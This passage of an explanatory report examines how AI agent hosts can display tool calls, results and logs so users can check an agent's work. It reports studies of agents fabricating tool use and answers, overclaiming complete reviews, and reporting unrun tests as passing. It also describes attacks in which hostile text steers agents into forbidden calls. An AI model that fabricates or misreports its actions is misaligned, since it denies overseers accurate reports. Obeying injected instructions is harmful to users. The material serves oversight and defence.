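  "arguments": {
    "to": "auditor@example.com",
    "attachment": "report.csv"
  }
}
```

The user wanted to email the auditor, and the auditor should get a report. The breach is in how the agent made the file, two or three steps earlier.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, one that a person can recognize only by relating the proposed call to earlier events. A local violation, such as an email to a prohibited recipient, is evident from the call and its inputs. Raw arguments, previews and editable forms all present the same call, so none of them is enough on its own to reveal a cumulative violation. Recognizing the incomplete total in the email to Dana also requires knowing about earlier events, although nobody broke a rule there.

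The researchers designed an interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, to make cumulative violations visible. It shows the user's original restriction word for word at the top, followed by the file's history and a card with the exact tool, file and recipient. Directly above the buttons, it displays a short statement that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that the call would transfer it to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events behind the statement. The interface does not label the call as a violation, so the user has to compare the consequence with the restriction.

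The statement depends on a program that records every tool event and tracks where each file came from. When the agent writes a new file from several inputs, the program adds up their origins:

```text
origins(new file) ⊇ origins(input 1) ∪ ... ∪ origins(input k)
```

The new file inherits every origin of every input, whether or not the agent copied anything from it. This rule is deliberately cautious, but on its own it would be too broad for the auditor's case, because a legitimate file of totals also comes from the raw rows. The program therefore records how each file arose, for example by derivation or by copying, and checks the restriction against that record. If the record is incomplete, the program reports "unknown" and treats the call as neither safe nor forbidden.

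### An experiment with four prompts

Hossain and colleagues then tested whether such an interface changes decisions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. After two practice trials, each person decided on 12 requests from an agent. Six were benign and six broke the user's restriction. The requests came from tasks involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, with up to 12 steps before the decision. Each interface yielded 120 decisions on unsafe requests, 80 on cumulative violations and 40 on local ones.

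The main measure was the unsafe approval rate, the share of forbidden requests that people approved. Anyone could bring it to zero by refusing everything, so the researchers also counted approvals of benign requests.

| Interface | What it displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | A brief description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) |
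| Exact arguments | The description and the call's inputs | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) |
| Chronological log | The inputs, the user's restriction and all events in order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) |
| Consequence ledger | The same facts as the log, organized by consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) |

The unsafe approval rate fell at every step, and most of the fall came from giving people more information. When participants saw the exact arguments, as MCP's interface recommendations call for, they still approved more than four in ten of the unsafe requests. The improvement over a short description is uncertain. The researchers published an interval only for the comparison between the log and the ledger. For the 11.7-point difference between description and arguments, a rough calculation that treats all decisions as independent gives a 95% interval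 from about a 1-point increase in unsafe approvals to a 24-point decrease. Accounting for each person having made several decisions would usually widen that interval.

The log interface added both the user's restriction and the history, so either or both could have caused the fall from 43.3% to 32.5%. A one-line reminder of the restriction might have produced much of that fall. The participants were also reviewing other people's tasks. Someone who had typed "summary totals only" a few minutes earlier would remember at least some of that restriction, and might gain less from seeing it again.

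The ledger and the log contained identical facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of how the facts were organized. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true difference under their statistical model, runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The ledger probably helped, but it may have made no difference. For benign requests, the adjusted difference was 1.7 points fewer approvals, with an interval from 10.9 fewer to 7.5 more.

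The breakdown by type of violation is based on small numbers. Participants approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations with the ledger and 29 of 80 with the log. For local violations, which can be recognized from the call alone, they approved 7 of 40 with the ledger and 10 of 40 with the log. For violations that depended on a chain across several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each interface. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement compresses such a chain too much, and they suggest a diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

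### Time, effort and the mix of requests

Better decisions took longer. The last column of this table multiplies the median time by 100 to show how much time approvals might take in a long session. Wang and colleagues write that a single coding task can trigger dozens of approval prompts, so 100 is a reasonable number for a long session.

| Interface | Comprehension | Workload score | Median time per decision | Time for 100 calls |
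|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 57.1% | 27.3 | 16.3 s | 27 minutes |
| Exact arguments | 67.9% | 31.6 | 23.4 s | 39 minutes |
| Chronological log | 76.7% | 44.3 | 38.6 s | 64 minutes |
| Consequence ledger | 81.7% | 43.0 | 33.2 s | 55 minutes |

These totals are rough, because a few very slow decisions would raise the true total without changing the median, and people may speed up with practice or stop reading. By these estimates, showing exact arguments instead of a short description adds about 12 minutes per 100 calls, and showing the full log adds 37.

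People took about five seconds less per decision with the ledger than with the log, and the interval for this difference (0.1 to 11 seconds) just excludes zero. Their workload scores on a standard questionnaire were almost the same for both. Organizing the evidence seems to have saved people some searching, but they still had to read it. Their confidence was also more realistic with the ledger, with a Brier score of 0.143 compared with 0.164 for the log. This score is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the actual outcome, so 0 is perfect and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

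Half of the requests in the experiment were malicious, far more than in ordinary use. If only one request in 100 were malicious and people approved at the same rates, a reviewer with the ledger would refuse about 14 of the 99 legitimate calls, and a reviewer with the short description would refuse about 8. The rates would probably change, though, because people who rarely see a malicious request may stop looking for one. Hossain and colleagues expect this habituation to become the main risk. They did not preregister their analysis, that is, publicly commit to it before collecting the data, and they describe the results as exploratory.

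### The program behind the consequence statement

In the experiment, the consequence statements were correct. In real use, the tracking program has to identify the consequences itself, and the user never sees any it misses. Hossain and colleagues tested the program separately on 120 violating requests. It flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alarms on 120 benign requests. Like people, it did worse on violations that depended on earlier steps, detecting 69 of 80, compared with 38 of 40 local ones. When the researchers removed its memory of earlier events, it caught only 16 of the 80.

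The program can also block calls automatically. In simulated attacks on agents built on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs. When the program blocked both violations and unknown cases, those numbers fell to 6 and 7, and each agent completed four fewer of its 120 benign tasks. The researchers suggest that software should block the clear violations and people should decide the unknown cases, with the missing evidence pointed out to them. They have not yet tested that arrangement, or whether users would notice a wrong consequence statement. Users might miss such an error because a confident summary gives them a reason not to open the evidence.

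An MCP host could keep such a record of calls and results, but it can't see what happens inside a server. If a single tool read the invoices and wrote `report.csv`, the host would record one call and have to rely on the server's report of what went into the file. When the researchers withheld part of the event record from the program, it detected 51 of the 80 cumulative violations instead of 69. Blocking every unknown case under those conditions reduced the agent's completion rate on benign tasks to 76.7%.

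## Showing results, and the calls that stay off the screen

An approval prompt comes too early to catch some mistakes. In the travel task, the call to `search_expenses` looked fine, and the first sign of trouble was the `total_rows` field in the result. That result was a single block of data. Other results have several parts for different readers, and the host application decides where each part goes.

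### The parts of a result

Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol specification, a tool result can contain a list of content items, a block of structured data and an error flag. The protocol has no recommendation on showing results, so the last column of this table is a suggestion.

| Part | What it holds | What the user needs from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Any text the server sends | The whole text, at least on request |
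| Image or audio | Media encoded as a long string of characters | A picture or a player |
| Resource link | A document's name and address, without its contents | A way to open the document |
| Embedded resource | The document itself | A way to open the document |
| Structured data | Any JSON value | A table or an expandable list |
| Error flag | Whether the tool failed | A visible sign, with the error text |

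Servers should also send structured data as text, but the two versions can differ. In one of the specification's examples, the structured data gives an ID, a name and an email address for each of two people, while the text leaves out the IDs. If a host showed the user the structured data but passed only the text to the model, the user might wonder why the agent was asking for an ID that was already on the screen.

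The expenses server might also return a link to the March receipts, which the agent might then open. The server doesn't have to include that document in its general list of resources, so the user may be able to find the link only in the result. If the document later changes, the user needs the copy that the model read.

When a tool fails, the model normally gets the error message and can try again. In the specification's example, a tool rejects a departure date because it "must be in the future". If the model picks a later date to make the call succeed, it has changed the user's request. If the screen shows only the successful call, the user may not notice the change until the booking confirmation arrives.

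### One line on the screen, a page in the context

Servers can attach an audience label to each content item. The value "user" marks it for the person, "assistant" for the model, and a server can give both. Suppose the developer of the expenses server writes a separate text for each reader:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "Found your travel expenses for March.",
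      "annotations": { "audience": ["user"] }
    },
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "2026-03-04, flight, 420 USD ... Page 1 of 2.",
      "annotations": { "audience": ["assistant"] }
    }
  ]
}
```

The second text, shortened here, could fill a page with dates, booking codes and tax details. A host that follows the labels shows the user one line and gives the model the full text. The line is true, and most people would rather read it than the booking codes. But "Page 1 of 2" appears only in the model's copy, so the user doesn't see the sign that expenses are missing.

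The Model Context Protocol documentation describes these labels as hints and suggests that hosts use them to filter content. It also defines a priority from 0 (entirely optional) to 1 (effectively required), which hosts can use to decide what to include in the model's context. If the server sent the page notice as a separate item with a priority of 0.1, a host short of context space might drop it, and neither the user nor the model would see it.

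The labels are useful when, for example, a chart is meant for the user and would only take up space in the model's context. But the server writes them, so a hostile developer could mark text "assistant" to hide it from the user. A host can safely use the labels to choose what to display first, as long as the user can still open every item and see which ones the model received.

### Questions from a server

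The expenses server might need to know whether to count expenses that a manager hasn't approved yet. It can ask with an `input_required` result, which contains a question for the host to display:

```json
{
  "method": "elicitation/create",
  "params": {
    "mode": "form",
    "message": "Include expenses awaiting approval?",
    "requestedSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
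        "include_pending": { "type": "boolean", "default": true }
      },
      "required": ["include_pending"]
    }
  }
}
```

The host displays the form, but the server supplies the text, which a user could easily mistake for the agent's or the host's. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) therefore requires hosts to make clear which server is requesting information, and to let users decline, cancel, and review and change their answers before sending them. These rules use MUST, which is stronger than the SHOULD used for showing a tool's inputs.

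Two servers can report the same unverified name, so that name may not be enough to show the user which server is involved. A name the user chose during set-up, along with the server's address, would be more reliable.

A form's default values can also influence the answer. Hosts that support defaults should fill them in beforehand, so someone who clicks straight through the form in the example would include the unapproved expenses, because the server's developer chose that default. A host could mark such a value as "suggested by Expenses".

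Servers must not use forms to ask for passwords, payment details or other secrets that grant access. Instead, the server sends a web address, and the user enters the secret on the server's own page, outside the host. The host must show the full address, get the user's consent before opening it, and open it so that neither the host nor the model can read what the user types. It should also highlight the domain, because `yourbank.example.net` belongs to whoever runs `example.net`, which may not be your bank.

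A correct display doesn't prevent every deception. The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe an attack in which Alice, a malicious user, triggers a request to connect an outside account. Her host displays the address correctly, but she sends the link to Bob, another user of the same server. Bob opens it and authorizes the connection, thinking it is for his own account, and the server attaches his access to Alice's account. Bob never saw the consent screen in Alice's host, so the server has to check that the same person started the request and opened the link.

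The Agent Client Protocol lets agents ask users questions through a client. It adopts the July 2026 rules, except that the client must identify the agent that is asking. If the agent is passing on a question from a server, the user would need the server's name as well as the agent's to know who wants the answer.

### Interfaces supplied by servers

An optional extension called MCP Apps lets a server supply an interactive web page, such as a sortable table of expenses, for the host to display inside the conversation. *SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025) requires hosts to run the page in a sandbox that keeps it from reading or altering the rest of the application. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps* lists Claude, Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot in VS Code among the hosts that support the extension.

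These tools can show the user far more than they give the model. The table below follows Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Patterns*, a guide for developers.

| Field of the result | Does the model read it? | Does the server's page receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| `content` | Yes | Yes |
| `structuredContent` | Only if `content` is empty | Yes |
| `_meta` | No | Yes |

The documentation for the official Model Context Protocol Python kit says, "The model reads content; the iframe is for humans." (An iframe is a web page inside another.) The user might see all five March expenses in a table in the iframe while the model receives only "Displayed the user's March expenses". The user would naturally assume that the model could see the table too, but if they asked which expense was the largest, the model would have no data to answer from.

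The middle row of the table is also less certain than it looks. Salomon and colleagues say structured data stays out of the model's context, but the developer guide warns that some hosts include more of the result than the specification requires. A small label on the table, such as "the model has not read this data", would make this clear to the user.

The same guide advises developers to write `content` for the model, not the user. Its sample text introduces a revenue chart and includes the instruction "do not describe the chart contents in your response". This is a sensible way to avoid repetition, but it is also an instruction from a server to the model that the user never sees, and a host that scanned results for hidden instructions might flag it.

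The page can also send text back. Salomon and colleagues let it post a message into the conversation in the role of "user", and the host may ask for consent first but doesn't have to. The page can update the model's context without posting a message. Hosts should give that update to the model and may show it to the user.

Suppose the user hides the hotel row in the expenses table to look at the other figures. The page sends the model an update that the user is viewing four expenses. The user then types "Mail the total to Dana", and the agent sends a total without the hotel. Unless the host displays the update, the user can't tell where the lower figure came from. Each update also overwrites the last one, so a host has to save the earlier versions to be able to explain an old answer.

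These pages can look like part of the host. A server can request that its page appear without a border or background, and the host can supply its own fonts and colours to match. This keeps the screen tidy, but it also makes a hostile page easier to mistake for the host, and Salomon and colleagues list phishing as a threat. A label such as "Supplied by Expenses" should therefore sit outside the page's frame, where the page can't remove or imitate it. Messages that the page posts in the role of "user" also need a label, or they will look as if the person typed them.

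ChatGPT gives server-supplied interfaces similar powers. According to OpenAI's *Reference* for developers, these interfaces receive the full tool result, can call tools directly, and can update the context the model reads.

### Collapsed and truncated results

Collapsing a result hides the least, because the host still has the text and can show it on request. In Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop or Cline, for example, a user who missed `total_rows` could expand the result and find it.

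When a result is truncated, the user needs to know whether the host shortened the display, the model's copy or both. "Output truncated" doesn't specify which, so a clearer notice would give both counts, such as "You see 40 of 3,000 lines; the model read 500."

Large files can bypass the model. Some hosts limit the size of a result, so the Model Context Protocol guide suggests that the server's page fetch a big PDF in chunks of up to 500 kilobytes. The user can then read the whole document in a viewer, but the model receives only a notice that the viewer is open. To answer a question about page 12, the agent needs to get the text another way, and the user should be able to see how it did.

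### Calls inside code

Some agents write a short program that calls several tools, instead of calling them one at a time. For the travel task, the program might look like this:

```python
rows = []
for page in [1, 2]:
    result = search_expenses("travel", "2026-03", page)
    rows += result["rows"]
print(sum(row["usd"] for row in rows))
```

The program makes two calls and prints one number, and only that number enters the model's context. This saves a lot of space when there are thousands of rows, and a program is less likely than a language model to add them incorrectly. But neither the user nor the model sees the individual expenses, so neither would notice if page 2 contained a refund that the server had recorded as a positive amount.

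Here the host would have to show the program, the two calls it made and both results, because showing only what the model read would reveal just one number. The host can do this if the program's calls pass through it. If the program connects to the server directly, the host may have only the printed output. The recommendation that MCP hosts log tool use is broad enough to cover calls from code, but it doesn't include letting users open the log.

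Approval is harder too. A user who reads the program above can work out both calls in advance. But if it ended with `send_email(to=result["manager"])`, the user couldn't see the address until the program ran, and would be approving an email without knowing who would receive it. A host could pause the program at that line and request approval again, showing the real address.

### Subagents and background work

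An agent can also hand part of a task to a subagent, a second agent with its own context. If the main agent delegated the expense search, the subagent would read the three rows and report, "Travel spending in March was $825." The main agent would never receive `total_rows`, so nothing in its context would indicate that the figure might be wrong.

In the main conversation, that report takes the place of a tool result, although a language model wrote it. If a host displays subagent reports and tool results in the same style, a summary looks like data from a server. It would be clearer to label the report as the subagent's and to place the subagent's calls and results one level below it. The host has those calls and results if it runs the subagent itself, but it may have only the report if another company does.

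Other calls happen in the background with no model involved. Servers can offer tools that only their own web pages may call, and hosts must leave these out of the model's tool list. In the Model Context Protocol guide, a monitoring page calls such a tool every two seconds, or 1,800 times an hour. A trace that gave each call its own line would make everything else hard to find.

Grouping repeated calls into a single line, such as "status checked 1,800 times", works well for calls that only read data. But another tool in the same guide, also hidden from the model, changes the number of items in a shopping cart. A host that grouped or hid every call made by a web page would also hide that change. Unless the page sent an update, the model might not have the new number either and could describe the old cart to the user. Salomon and colleagues allow hosts to ask for approval of calls that a page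 starts, and they want hosts to log those calls for security review, but users may not be able to open that log.

### The costs of showing raw results

Hosts have good reasons not to show every result, including other people's privacy. An expense row might include the note "Room shared with J. Ortiz, step-free access needed". The user asked only for a total, but anyone who sees the trace during a screen share, or receives it with a support request, learns something about Ortiz's health.

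Results can also contain credentials. An agent that reads a configuration file to find out why a program won't start may receive the database password along with the setting it was looking for. If the host displays and stores the whole result, the password ends up on the screen and in the log. The MCP specification requires servers to sanitize their outputs but doesn't explain what they should remove.

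Some results are also unreadable. Text can't hold raw image data, so servers encode it in letters and digits, which makes it a third longer. One 500-kilobyte chunk becomes about 680,000 characters, or more than 200 printed pages. Nobody can check a picture in that form, so it is better to show the user the picture itself and offer the raw data as a download. Database output and program logs are harder to present because they are readable in principle, but only a specialist can tell which line matters.

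### Masking and its price

Masking replaces a sensitive value with a placeholder. A host can mask a value at several points, and the point it chooses determines who can still see the original.

| Where the host masks the value | Who can still read it | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model reads the result | The server and the host's software | The agent can't use the value in a later call, unless the host puts it back |
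| On the screen only | The model, and anyone who opens the log | The model may repeat the value in an answer or send it to another server |
| In the stored log only | The model, and the user during the task | Later reviewers can't check the exact value |

The software first has to recognize what is sensitive. Access keys that always start with the same characters are easy to find, but a password made of ordinary words looks like any other text. Broader rules catch more secrets but also hide harmless data. A rule that masks every 16-digit number to protect payment cards might also mask booking references that the user needs to match an expense to a receipt.

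Even a correct mask can hide evidence of a mistake. If the host replaced the note about the shared room with "[personal data]", it would protect Ortiz's privacy, but the user could no longer see that a colleague should pay half of the hotel bill. A narrower mask, "Room shared with [colleague]", would keep the useful part, but it requires software that can interpret the sentence, and that software also makes mistakes.

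The wording of the placeholder matters most in approval prompts. Suppose hostile text has led the agent to add an access key to the email to Dana. If the host deleted the key from the display, the email would look normal. Showing "[access key ending in 7f2c]" in its place would let the user see that the email contains a secret and block it, without the full key appearing on the screen.

Using the same placeholder for the same value throughout a task also lets the user see that a key from one result appears in a later call. The host should assign these placeholders at random rather than by hashing the values. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so a program can hash them all in moments and find the match.

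Keeping the secret out of the conversation from the start is safer still. The Model Context Protocol's rules for sensitive questions require the user to enter a password on the server's own page, so the host has nothing to mask. The drawback is that the host receives no direct report of what happened on that page. Its trace can record that the user agreed to open the address, but not whether they finished or what access they granted.

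## Checking the agent's account against the record

At the end of the travel task, the agent writes, "You spent $825 on travel in March, and I've emailed the total to Dana." This is the agent's account, the model's own description of what it did. The host application may also have kept a record, a log of the calls and results that passed through it. For this task the record is short:

```text
10:02:11  search_expenses  category=travel, month=2026-03
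          returned         flight 420, hotel 310, train 95; total_rows=5
10:02:15  send_email       to=dana@example.com, subject="March travel",
                           body="Total travel spending in March: $825."
          returned         success
```

A user can test the account with six checks, in this order:

| Check | What the user compares | In the travel task |
|---|---|---|
| Did the call happen? | The actions the agent claims and the entries in the record | Yes, one search and one email |
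| With which arguments? | The inputs and the request | The category, month and address are right |
| What came back? | The result and any figures the agent quotes | Three amounts, and a count of five |
| Does the answer follow? | The answer and the results | 420 + 310 + 95 = 825, so the sum is right |
| What did the agent leave undone? | The calls it made and the calls the task needed | It never requested page 2, so two of the five rows are missing |
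| Does the outside world agree? | The answer and a source the agent didn't use | The user has to look |

If the first check fails, the user can stop, because without a search there is no result to support the $825 figure. The fourth check depends on the agent's exact wording. "These three expenses come to $825" follows from the result, but calling $825 the "total travel spending" is justified only if there were no other travel expenses.

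The fifth check is harder than the first four because a call that was never made leaves no entry. The user has to know what the task required, and in this record only `total_rows` shows that a call is missing. If the server's developer hadn't added that field, the record would look complete, and the user could find the mistake only by checking the expense system.

### Why the host has to keep the record

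The user could ask the agent, "Did you read every page?" The reply might well be true, but it would come from the same model, so the user would still need the record to verify it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) points out that in coding sessions the agent writes both its plan and its final report, while the software around it logs each call as it happens. The model may also lack the evidence to answer correctly, for example if a subagent made the calls.

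Transluce, a non-profit research lab, described an early case in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025). Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. The model still claimed to have run Python programs, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT, and when testers questioned such claims, it often defended them with more invented details. Testers could have disproved the claims immediately by checking a log of the model's tool calls.

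The model's own transcript can't serve as the record either, because a model can write what looks like a call without any call taking place. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs of 13 models that it classed as semantically wrong. The share with fabricated tool use ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. The commercial models produced 469 semantically wrong runs without a tool call, and in 462 of these the model had written an action and a final answer in a single output. The software gave priority to the final answer and ended the run before executing the action, so the answer contained the result the model had predicted.

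These are older models, and the rates depend heavily on the software around them. Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with its native calling format. But a user who read only the model's text would have seen an action followed by a plausible figure, with no sign that the request was never sent.

The host should also store the record where the agent's tools can't change it. Many coding agents can edit any file in the user's project, so they could overwrite a log kept there, by accident or because of a hostile instruction.

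### Answers that the tool didn't return

A call can also run and return nothing usable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 questions that a model could answer only by using a tool, on topics like account balances and flight statuses, and then made the tool fail every time. Their main analysis covers 688 of the questions and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

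The paper classed 14.1% of the responses as dishonest. Most of these gave a value that the tool's result couldn't support, without warning the user. The others declined to answer but invented a reason, such as "I am not able to access account balances", even though the tool existed to do that. In either case, a user who opened the result would have seen what went wrong.

The rate of dishonest responses depended mostly on whether the tool reported its failure. When the result had the status "error", none of the responses were dishonest under the researchers' standard prompt. When the status was "ok" but the value was corrupted, 23.3% were, and when a placeholder had replaced the value, 45.3% were. This is a problem for hosts that mask sensitive values before the model reads them, because they produce this kind of result on purpose. However, the researchers also counted responses as dishonest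 if they only passed on the unusable text, and a user who reads that their balance is "[REDACTED]" will soon realize that the value is missing.

Adding a sentence to the prompt that made the model label the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before answering reduced the dishonest share to 0.87%. The labels were faithful at least 99.7% of the time, so developers can make an agent's account much more reliable with little effort. The added sentence probably would not have helped in the travel task, where the search succeeded and every row it returned was valid.

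A second language model could check the agent's account, but its verdicts are more dependable when it has a definite value to compare. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), two model judges sorted agents' behaviour into categories, and their agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they compared answers with known correct values, agreement rose to 0.91. In the same paper, a monitoring model that based its checks on structured tool outputs reduced fabrication.

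### Files that agents never opened

Current agents often skip part of a long task, as the agent in the travel task did, and many don't mention it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files fitted into each model's context, and the prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review.

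The researchers measured coverage from the record of tool calls, counting a file as read if at least one line unique to it reached the agent or one of its subagents. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged what each agent had claimed in its final message and report. The table shows three of the twelve models, with 100 runs each, and the overall result.

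| Model | Read from every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All twelve | 32.1% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 35.9% |

The last two columns together make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, but they pose different problems for the user. The first check, looking for the calls, exposes a false claim to have read every file. If the agent says nothing about its coverage, the user has no claim to test and has to compare the record with the full list of files.

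The researchers had planted defects in the material, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read from every file. Requiring the agents to use subagents improved coverage, but a large majority of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

### Plans, logs and reports in 5,851 coding sessions

Smyth and colleagues set the tasks themselves, whereas Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used sessions that developers had recorded in their own projects. There were 5,851 sessions with 355,942 tool calls, and about 83% came from one product, Claude Code. The two researchers compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its calls and its final report.

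The first measure, omission, is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. It averaged 90.6%, so a report covered about one action in eleven on average. Much of this omission follows from how short the reports were. The median session had 59 actions, the median report made four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action. For a report with four claims about 59 actions, omission can't fall below 93%, even if every claim is true and one of them, such as "I read all the settings files", covers a dozen actions.

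The second measure, recoverability, has the same problem. A language model read only the report and listed the types of action it implied, and the researchers scored the list against the log from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.20, but even a correct list of four actions would score only 0.13 against a log of 59. Both measures show that a report is a poor substitute for the log, but not that the reports were misleading. Omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

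The researchers also tested whether reports drift towards the plan when the agent does something else. They reduced plan, log and report to sequences of six action types, such as "read" and "write", and calculated two numbers:

```text
divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / length of plan
repair     = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] / length of report
```

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read the settings, write a fix and execute the tests. It reads two files, writes the fix and stops, but reports, "I fixed the bug and all tests pass." The plan is read, write, execute; the log is read, read, write; and the report is write, execute. The plan and the log share two steps, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. The report shares two steps with the plan and one with the log, so repair is (2 − 1)/2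 = 0.5. A positive repair value means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps. The median repair score was zero, so the typical report was no closer to the plan than to the log, but the score rose with divergence (a rank correlation of 0.55). Part of that rise follows from the definitions. If the log contains the whole plan in order, every step that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so repair can't be positive. But in the sessions that diverged most, the typical report was closer to the plan than to the log, which the definitions don't explain. The effect is therefore probably real, but smaller than the correlation suggests.

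One agent reported "All tests pass", but the only commands in its log were text searches through the test files. Another claimed to have pushed its changes to a shared repository, but its log contained no push. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest treating claims about outcomes differently from claims about actions. A host can link "I edited the file" to the edit, but it should link "all tests pass" to a test run, and flag the claim if there wasn't one.

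The study could not measure how common such false claims are because its automatic check failed validation. On a sample of 99 claims, a language model judged that the log supported 66, while a person who read the same logs found support for 36. The sample included only claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so 36 of 99 isn't an estimate for reports in general. The result suggests that a host shouldn't tick claims on a model's judgment alone.

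### Grok's searches for Elon Musk's views

The record can also contain something important that the answer leaves out. In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt by asking for a one-word answer to which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine.

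The answer was "Israel". When Willison expanded the trace, he saw a web search for Musk's stance on the conflict and a search of the social network X for `from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)`. The answer gave no sign of either search, so a user who left the trace closed would have had no reason to suspect them.

The behaviour varied between runs. Willison describes another user's run in which Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When he changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok gave a long comparison of both sides. Willison found no mention of Musk in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer, and guessed that the behaviour was unintended.

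On 15 July, xAI confirmed the pattern. It explained that the model reasoned it had no opinion of its own, then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI changed the system prompt to tell Grok not to base its answers on the company's or Musk's stated beliefs. In this case the tool calls alone revealed the problem, because the search query contained Musk's account name. They could not show how much his posts influenced the answer, which might have been "Israel" even without them.

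### Linking each claim to its evidence

A host can make these checks quicker by storing an answer's provenance, meaning where each part of it came from. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on the subject. They describe an agent's run as a graph whose links connect calls, results and claims. For the travel task, one link might look like this, in an invented format:

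```json
{
  "claim": "Total travel spending in March: $825.",
  "call": "call-1",
  "arguments": { "category": "travel", "month": "2026-03" },
  "result_fields": ["rows[0].usd", "rows[1].usd", "rows[2].usd"],
  "linked_by": "agent"
}
```

This link would let the user click "$825" and see the three amounts behind it. Each detail in the link is correct, but the claim is still wrong, and the link doesn't reveal the error because it leaves out `total_rows`. The survey by Wang and colleagues distinguishes sources that an agent cites from sources that support the claim. An interface that opened the whole result and highlighted the three amounts would at least show the user the number 5.

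The last field matters because links differ in reliability. The host can record directly which call produced which result. A model or a person can add other links afterwards, but these are judgements. The least reliable links are those the agent declares itself, such as citations in its answer. Whether evidence supports a claim is always a judgement, however detailed the log. An interface that draws all these links in the same style makes the agent's citations look as reliable as the host's record.

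Influence is harder to establish than support. To find out whether Musk's posts changed Grok's answer, someone would have to rerun the question without those search results, many times because the answers vary. More detailed logging can't replace such a test. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers of auditable agents to log each step and spend the rest of their budget on being able to replay runs and on a consistent procedure for judging support.

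### Signed and independently stored logs

The checks so far assume that nobody has changed the record, which is reasonable when the host runs on the user's own computer. But if a company runs the agent and a customer disputes what the agent did, the company holds the main evidence and could edit it. Wang and colleagues surveyed agent systems and found none whose description established that its log was protected against later changes. Their survey started with fifteen chosen works and expanded from there, so it may have missed such systems.

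The basic technique is to chain hashes, calculating each one from the previous hash and the next entry. The record of the travel task has four entries, two calls and two results:

```text
h1 = hash(entry 1)
h2 = hash(h1 + entry 2)
h3 = hash(h2 + entry 3)
h4 = hash(h3 + entry 4)
```

If someone later changes `total_rows` from 5 to 3 in entry 2, h2, h3 and h4 all change. Deleting or reordering entries also changes the last hash. But the company could recalculate the whole chain after the edit, so the method works only if a copy of the original h4 is kept where the company can't replace it, such as with the customer or an independent storage service.

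The company can also sign h4 with a private key, a number that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. The company could still sign a second, edited version, but a customer who kept the first signature could prove that two versions exist.

A signature doesn't show that the record is complete, because a host that never logged the email could still sign the other entries with no sign of the gap. It also doesn't show that the expenses in the server's database are accurate or that $825 is the right total. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that provenance links can be wrong even in a record that nobody has tampered with.

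A user can find gaps in the host's record by comparing it with records kept by other parties. If the mail provider's log of outgoing messages lists an email to Dana that the host's record lacks, the host's record is incomplete. If the expenses server signed its results, the user could also prove that the server had sent `"total_rows": 5`, whatever the host's log contained.

To protect privacy, a company could publish only the hashes, which would let outsiders detect deleted or reordered entries without reading anyone's expenses.

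### True records of false data

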